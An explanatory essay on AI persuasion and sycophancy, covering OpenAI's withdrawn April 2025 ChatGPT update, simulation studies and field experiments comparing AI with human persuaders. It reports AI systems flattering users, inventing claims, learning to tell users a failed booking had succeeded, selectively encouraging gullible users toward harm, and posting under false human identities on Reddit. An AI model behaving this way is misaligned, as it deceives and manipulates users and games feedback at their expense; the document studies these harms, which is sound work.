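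Wei and colleagues did not test the prosecutors on people. In their simulation, invented claims were associated with larger changes of belief, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive to real people. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but training on a simulated audience could plausibly produce a persuader that lies more without persuading people any better. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that its trained persuader also works on simulated people it had not encountered in training. That kind of success would not rule out the problem, because different simulated audiences may share the same flaws. Chen found the same excess of patience in language models from two companies.

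Data from real people can correct such errors. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the result on people, retraining the learner model on their behaviour and searching again, and they expect that repeating this will often produce the desired behaviour. The system then waits for people once per cycle instead of once per attempt. The number of cycles needed depends on how good the initial model is, and nobody has measured this for persuasion.

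Searching on a model also changes who can notice manipulation. In a live test, some people see the clumsy versions and can complain or warn others. In a simulated search, those versions are discarded before release, so the public sees only the versions the search kept. But developers can read every simulated conversation beforehand. Wei and colleagues could count the invented claims as they increased, and reduced them by combining advice on honest strategies, examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for misconduct.

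## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the change within days because the new version flattered people too much. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with its users and praises them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings and tested it on users before releasing it, much as publishers test headlines and advertisers test slogans. Outsiders can date most of the steps to the day from the company's own account and later reporting.

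### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains its models. It takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, much as Meta did for AdLlama, but scores the answers with several reward signals instead of one model that predicts clicks. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

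The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT's users can press. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = w × M + (1 − w) × U

where M is the score from the main signal, U is the score from users' thumbs, and w is the weight of the main signal. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on M and 5 on U, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If w is 80%, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If w is 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although the main signal still prefers the frank one. The order flips when w falls below two thirds. Training keeps favouring whichever kind of answer is ahead, so a small change in the weights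 can change the model's behaviour a lot.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, a single change that lowers w by five points, to 75%, does no harm, but three such changes lower it to 65%, and the flattering answer wins.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who gets bad advice in a pleasant tone may press thumbs-up at once and discover the problem weeks later, when she is unlikely to change her rating.

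### What the checks could and couldn't detect

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, which generally looked good, and safety tests, which dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Staff with experience of designing the model's behaviour also talked to it, and a small share of the public used it in an A/B test. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

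That last detail comes from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into the A/B test. A version called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

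The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update to earn thumbs-up ratings and the test counted those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' approval is a poor guide to the quality of an answer, the training and the test share that flaw, and a good score would show that the training had raised approval but not that the answers had improved. Amazon's tests of its Prime pages had a similar flaw, because they counted mistaken sign-ups as successes.

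OpenAI says that some of the staff who talked to the model found its behaviour slightly "off" and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts might be compatible if the discussion never reached the formal review, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

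OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the A/B test and launched the update because users had liked the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Managers have good reason to be wary of trusting experts' hunches over tests, because most ideas that skilled staff believe in fail when a company tries them on users. But those tests correct guesses about what users will click or buy. The Model Behavior team objected that users would like HH for the wrong reasons, and more data on how much users liked it could not show whether the team was right.

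### Days for one version, months for another

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive odd emails from users. Late in the month, the company releases a version called GG |
| 24 to 25 April | OpenAI releases HH |
| 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gets before each conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours |
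| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |
| August | OpenAI makes the less flattering GPT-5 the default |

The April timeline is evidence against the idea that people notice manipulation too slowly. Users complained right away, and OpenAI had a partial fix three days after the release began. By comparison, Amazon took more than six years to shorten its cancellation screens in the United States. OpenAI could act quickly partly because ChatGPT's users shared one default model, which it could change for all of them at once.

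A minority who dislike flattery could explain why the public objected to a model that test users had preferred. Suppose that 5% of people can't stand flattery and the rest mildly enjoy it. A test on 100,000 people would include 5,000 who hate the new version, but each would see only their own odd conversations, and the average rating would go up. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same 5% would be 25 million people, who could compare screenshots. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Anyone who read about this could try something similar. The Times says that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have gone on liking HH until OpenAI withdrew it.

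The other reading is that people noticed HH because the change was so abrupt. The best evidence for this is GG. After the release of HH went wrong, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. Yet GG had been in use for about a month without a comparable outcry, and OpenAI went back to it to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The first less validating default that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention is GPT-5, in August. By that count, OpenAI took a few days to correct HH and more than four months to correct GG.

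If OpenAI had reached HH's level of flattery in ten small steps, each A/B test might well have favoured the slightly more flattering version, and users would never have seen a sharp change from one day to the next. This is speculation, but it assumes only the preference that users showed in the real test.

An earlier sign came in March, when people emailed Altman and other company leaders about incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as no person ever had. Some may have written before GG came out, so GG may not fully explain the emails. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The people most affected were also unlikely to notice the flattery, because they experienced it as insight. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations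 with ChatGPT, but it's unclear from these cases how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

Harm this rare would have been hard to detect in an A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If their condition led them to use ChatGPT more, the extra use would have counted in the new version's favour.

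OpenAI also took months to act on a suggestion from its own researchers. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and they proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some of the researchers' colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only after reports of severe effects on some users.

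### Flattering only the people who fall for it

HH flattered almost anyone, which made it easy to catch. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also produce a model that targets users more selectively.

The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted this, and they couldn't see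 the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Some were gullible or overdependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This earned more reward than treating all users the same way could have.

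A model like this is hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with that share of susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant, though it stopped lying, started talking people out of their trips.

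The main weakness of this study is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Nobody knows what share of real users reward harmful advice in this way. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on ratings led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. Those results support the general mechanism but not the finding that models target particular users.

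Later research suggests that the pressure towards flattery is real but uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies, which developers can use for training. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

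When a user made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a personal conflict, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most similar to ChatGPT users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the feedback OpenAI added may have been one of the kinds more likely to favour flattery.

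Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The newer result suggests a broader effect, at least when the profile is in that position. It doesn't show that models single out gullible people, though a profile would give them the information to do so.

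### Whether people recognise flattery

The complaints about HH show that some people recognise extreme flattery. Experiments with milder flattery are less reassuring. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with people who answer requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of internet forum disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

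In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

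Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the same research, reports that people who had talked to the critical version mentioned objectivity about as often. Participants' descriptions therefore gave hardly any clue whether the chatbot had flattered them.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. Their alternative was a chatbot that disapproved, with no neutral version, so people may have disliked criticism more than they liked praise. Naveed and Fain (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people each discuss political questions with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 each ask one of the same versions for advice on emails they had written. One version was instructed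 to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly, and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions.

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the flattering versions detectably higher than the version without instructions. This might mean that flattery beyond the usual amount does not increase approval, but each version had only about 50 users per task. By the sample-size rule given earlier, a study with groups that small can reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

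Participants also didn't rate the most flattering version lower. In a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, that version was right 8.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accurate version. People discussing a four-day working week or polishing an email have little chance to notice this.

Users also seem to respond differently to different styles of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes excitement, which is associated with favourable views of a chatbot, from obsequiousness, which is not. A company that tests versions of a chatbot on users would therefore tend to keep the excitement and remove the obsequiousness, just as a company that repeatedly tests subscription screens would tend to keep the tricks that don't anger customers.

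Some of the damage may also show up outside the conversation, where ratings of the chatbot would not record it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) describes one such harm, which people would probably blame on their friends.

Chatbot users can run their own experiments, unlike a website visitor who sees only one version of a page. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others had put the same question to a competing chatbot, and one had pretended to be a different person. If a user describes a quarrel from each side in separate chats and the chatbot agrees with them both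 times, those two answers are good evidence that it is flattering them.

But these people were already suspicious, and posters on a forum about ChatGPT are not typical users. Their memories could also be wrong. One wrote that the April release had been objective and that later versions had become too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of the flattering update that month. Others recognised the flattery and wanted it anyway, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma.

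### What OpenAI changed and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using people's feedback.

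OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety document for the model released in August 2025, lists reduced sycophancy among its main advances. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the score on a sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI was thus using A/B tests to measure the fault its April test had missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will leave a subtler kind, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

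OpenAI still had commercial reasons to favour HH after the rollback. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then, OpenAI had also begun to let customers choose a friendlier personality.

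OpenAI's later record is mixed. *GPT-5.1* reports that the new default-style model did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model anyway, so a worse score does not automatically block a launch. OpenAI does seem to have kept its promise to document small updates. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, gives safety results for the kind of incremental change that OpenAI did not announce in advance in April 2025. Outsiders can hardly check the most important promise, because a launch that OpenAI cancelled on its testers' advice might leave no public trace.

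Independent measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time in a set of questions about language research, compared with 54.8% when they told it to put accuracy first. Under pressure from the simulated user, it was right only 59.6% of the time. It is a small model, and Naveed and Fain did not compare it with GPT-4o, so these figures don't measure how much OpenAI has improved. A simple instruction made the model considerably more accurate under pressure, but the people who used that version liked it less.

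Other companies have the same problem. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, according to a 2026 passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, where users can seldom check the answer.

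## Speed within a conversation: AI against expert persuaders

A company that tests stimuli gains speed between encounters, by learning from one group of people what to show the next. A chatbot is also fast within a conversation, because it can write several paragraphs while a human persuader is still thinking of an opening sentence. This speed requires no search or learning from results, but it could still make manipulation harder to notice, because someone who receives dozens of claims in 15 minutes has little time to examine any of them.

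### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Until recently, AI did not seem to persuade better than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier comparisons and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Individual results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the exchange. The form had a large effect in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by one.

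Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used conversations throughout and recruited much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured changes of opinion about British policy proposals in the same way as the 2025 experiments, but either a human or an AI argued for the proposal. Nobody told participants which one they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade with facts and evidence.

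| Human persuaders | Number | Change of opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of online workers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals everyone argued about, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best of them could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

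The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations, presumably most of them spoken rather than typed. In the fourth experiment, they and the AI asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

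### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out how much of the AI's lead came from this difference in length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

The delay was easy to impose. The software held back each reply for a time drawn at random around an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder, because some models kept overshooting the word limit in their instructions and others kept undershooting it. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

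next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already complete. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55 words. This method matches the debaters' average length but not how their messages varied.

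The AI led a group of specially coached debaters by 4.1 points without limits, but its lead fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points, under the limits. The models kept the same knowledge and persuasive strategy, so knowing more or arguing more cleverly does not seem to have been enough to beat the debaters.

The experiment does not show whether length or delay mattered, because the limited AI's replies were both shorter and slower. Length is the more likely cause, because each conversation had at most ten turns. Replies of 55 words could add up to only about 550 words, however fast they came, while replies of 294 words could reach nearly 3,000. But the delay could also have had an effect, for example by giving people time to think of objections. Participants also rated the limited AI as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, which could have changed how they listened to it.

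A French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots provides some indirect evidence on how delivery matters. The site sometimes showed a stored answer at once instead of letting a new one unfold on the screen, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two in *Worth the Wait?*. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it unfold and 29% when it appeared in a fraction of a second. Visitors also called the instant version superficial and incorrect more often. Among answers that unfolded, speed had no detectable effect on votes. If persuasion works similarly, replying instantly makes an AI less persuasive, and the AI beat the debaters because of how much it wrote. However, the votes measured which answer visitors preferred rather than whether they changed their minds, and watching text unfold is different from waiting a minute and a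 half for any text to appear.

The software also limited the human persuaders. They couldn't paste text, which kept them from using an AI's words, and they couldn't type while their partner was writing. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds. Speaking is also faster than typing, and nobody has run this contest in spoken conversation. Part of the AI's lead may therefore come from making people type everything from scratch.

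The listener's reading speed also sets a limit. At a typical 240 or so words a minute, a 294-word reply from the AI takes 73 seconds to read. Someone talking to a debater waits 95 seconds for a reply and then reads for about 14. The AI therefore delivers roughly eight times as many words per minute of waiting and reading, but a model ten times as fast could not deliver many more, because it would have to wait for the listener to finish reading. A search across many people doesn't have this limit, since each person needs to read only one version.

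### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation when unlimited and about 12 when limited. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

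That relationship is strong, but it rests on 13 averages, and no one varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The coached debaters also fit it poorly. Before the second experiment, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

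The published figures imply that coaching raised these debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many but only drew with them. Either the debaters had some other strength that made up for the difference, or extra claims have less effect when they have to fit into a short message. Seeing exactly how the AI argued could have let the debaters copy a trick, but it did not let them type fast enough to argue the same way.

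Whether it is manipulation to overwhelm someone with facts depends on why the number of claims might matter. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The first two are ordinary persuasion, at least if the claims are true. The third is closer to manipulation, because it relies on a mental shortcut that works equally well for a bad case.

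In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford discusses earlier studies with similar results. He argues that chatbots persuade in the same way as people, by giving evidence and reasons, and have no secret formula for controlling minds. He compares chatbots to books, which have always been able to contain lies without giving liars power over every reader. He also expects people to stop trusting chatbots that keep misleading them.

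How quickly the effects faded is a rough test of whether people had thought about what they read. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much scrutiny. If the AI had rushed its listeners, its influence should have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%, so there is no sign that the AI's influence faded faster, though the human figure is too uncertain for a close comparison. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

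Most of the influence therefore disappeared without any warning or correction. A single conversation of this kind does little lasting harm, and it is also unclear how many people would argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes outside a paid experiment. Repeated conversations could either renew the effect or wear it out.

### Whether people notice false claims

After each conversation, participants said how much they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these answers with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in accuracy accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

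The fact-checker's own mistakes would make this correlation look weaker than it is, and a participant might spot an error without thinking that her partner had lied. But even if the correlation were several times as large, people would have little ability to detect a dishonest persuader. Knowing the subject helped somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

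Participants in these experiments could not look anything up for their partner or see how a claim turned out. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), gave people more chances to catch a persuader in a false claim. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a partner tried to persuade them to choose an answer that was sometimes wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) or a person who earned money for succeeding. Arguing for an answer you know is wrong is deception, so the experiment measured manipulation as well as persuasion. Participants chose the wrong answer Claude argued for 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human partners.

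Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it roughly four points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders did not decline. Claude's decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers, where its success fell by 1.6 points per question. The small decline for right answers could have been chance.

Some participants stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Being better informed, and so needing less advice, doesn't seem to explain this gap, because it should then also have appeared with human partners, whom people followed 59.1% of the time after such an experience and 60.0% otherwise. Bad arguments seem to have reduced people's willingness to follow the AI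 more than their willingness to follow a person. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's repetitive phrasing may also have shown people that it was trying to persuade them, which is how persuasion knowledge is supposed to work.

People do become more resistant within a single session, at least on questions where they already know some of the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't know the answers. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued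 against whatever the student had originally answered.

| Fifth question | Students learned the correct answers | AI's success after four right answers | AI's success after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

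Students who saw the answers learned to discount a bad adviser in four conversations, each lasting a minute or two. Students who did not see the answers trusted it as much as a good one. (The 48% in the last row is not reliably higher than the 38%.) Students trusted the AI from the start, and their trust fell only with evidence.

These results are compatible with the quiz. A decline of 1.6 points per question would total about 6 points after four conversations, which is too small to detect in groups of 35 to 60 students. Students without answers may have learned a little, but much less than those who had them. In the second experiment, they rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the accurate one but followed it anyway, which is another case of people partly noticing a problem without resisting it.

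Even with the answers, students could not tell why the AI was wrong, and they rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely. Someone who suspects deception has reason to stop using the adviser, but may keep using it for other questions if they suspect only an error.

Stafford's prediction that people will learn to distrust a misleading chatbot therefore seems right when they soon find out the truth, as with a quiz or faulty code. It is much less reliable for political and personal advice, where they may not find out for years, if ever. The MSN and Pandora experiments differed in the same way.

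### Reading signals that people do not choose to send

In all these conversations, the AI could respond only to what people wrote. *Sensed but Not Told*, by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), tested a chatbot that also received data from people's bodies. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against opinions they had stated beforehand. In two of the conversations, the software sent the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied between its last message and the person's answer. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

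While the sensing was secret, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

The differences are large, but the heartbeat data may not have caused them. Whenever the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions might have helped even if the data had been random numbers. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and an instruction to use them, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. This suggests that the combination made replies seem more adapted, but the check did not measure whether they persuaded anyone.

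The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals. A plain instruction to be more assertive might therefore have worked just as well. Each conversation was about a different topic, and with only 24 people, a few unusually persuasive topics could have affected the result.

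Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. People may discount a tactic they know about, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could also explain the drop. The amount that opinions actually moved did not fall comparably. If the effect is real, such a system would be reacting within seconds to responses that people may not be aware of. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but still couldn't tell during the conversation what it was doing with them.

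## Hidden persuasion in the field: a Reddit forum and an eight-week chatbot trial

In most experiments on AI conversation, participants sign up, are paid to keep talking, and don't choose the topic. Outside these experiments, a persuader has to find people who will listen, and may have reasons to hide what it is doing. Two field experiments tested persuasion that people did not know about. On a Reddit forum, AI accounts posing as humans changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. But in an eight-week trial, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views hardly changed those views.

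### AI accounts on a debating forum

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider, even in part. The forum bans undisclosed AI, so members had reason to assume they were arguing with people.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by a team at the University of Zurich, describes software that replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. It skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three versions. Language models wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model compared the replies in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left. A researcher checked the remaining reply, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

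The first version received only the post. The second also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third was trained on past replies that had earned deltas.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | Rank among the forum's experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal data | 18.0% | 98th percentile |
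| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 96th percentile |
| AI trained on past winners | 9.0% | 75th percentile |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | |

The experts were people who had earned at least 30 deltas before the year leading up to the experiment and had written at least 30 comments during that year.

Personal data made little difference, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The version trained on past winners seems to have produced worse replies, but the training may not be the cause, because that version used only OpenAI's GPT-4o while the other two used models from three companies.

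### How far to trust the advantage

The team discarded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If posters who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, discarding the deleted ones would inflate the AI's success rate. But it can't account for the whole advantage. If the three groups were equal in size, the published rates imply about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

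The human rate is easy to beat, though, because it covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one quick sentence. Two of the three AI versions also did better than nearly all of the experts, which is a more informative comparison. The team checked whether the AI had gained from replying early and found that its advantage remained.

A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but not how far their opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually receptive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can argue well on a debate forum, but much weaker evidence about people who haven't asked anyone to change their minds.

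Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares the result with an earlier OpenAI test, in which GPT-4o wrote arguments in the style of the same forum and paid raters judged them. The model reached about the 78th percentile of human writers, well below the 98th in the live experiment. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate a model's abilities. But the tests also differed in other ways, since the Zurich team used additional models, picked the best of 16 drafts and counted deltas instead of ratings.

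The Reddit experiment's accounts also lied about who they were. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A reader may give more weight to an argument from someone who claims personal experience of the subject. Because the claim is false, this is manipulation by the definition used here. The published figures don't separate the effect of the false identities from that of the arguments.

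### Who noticed

According to the team, the forum's users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet. Still, these users enjoy picking arguments apart, and readers' votes gave the accounts more than 10,000 "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

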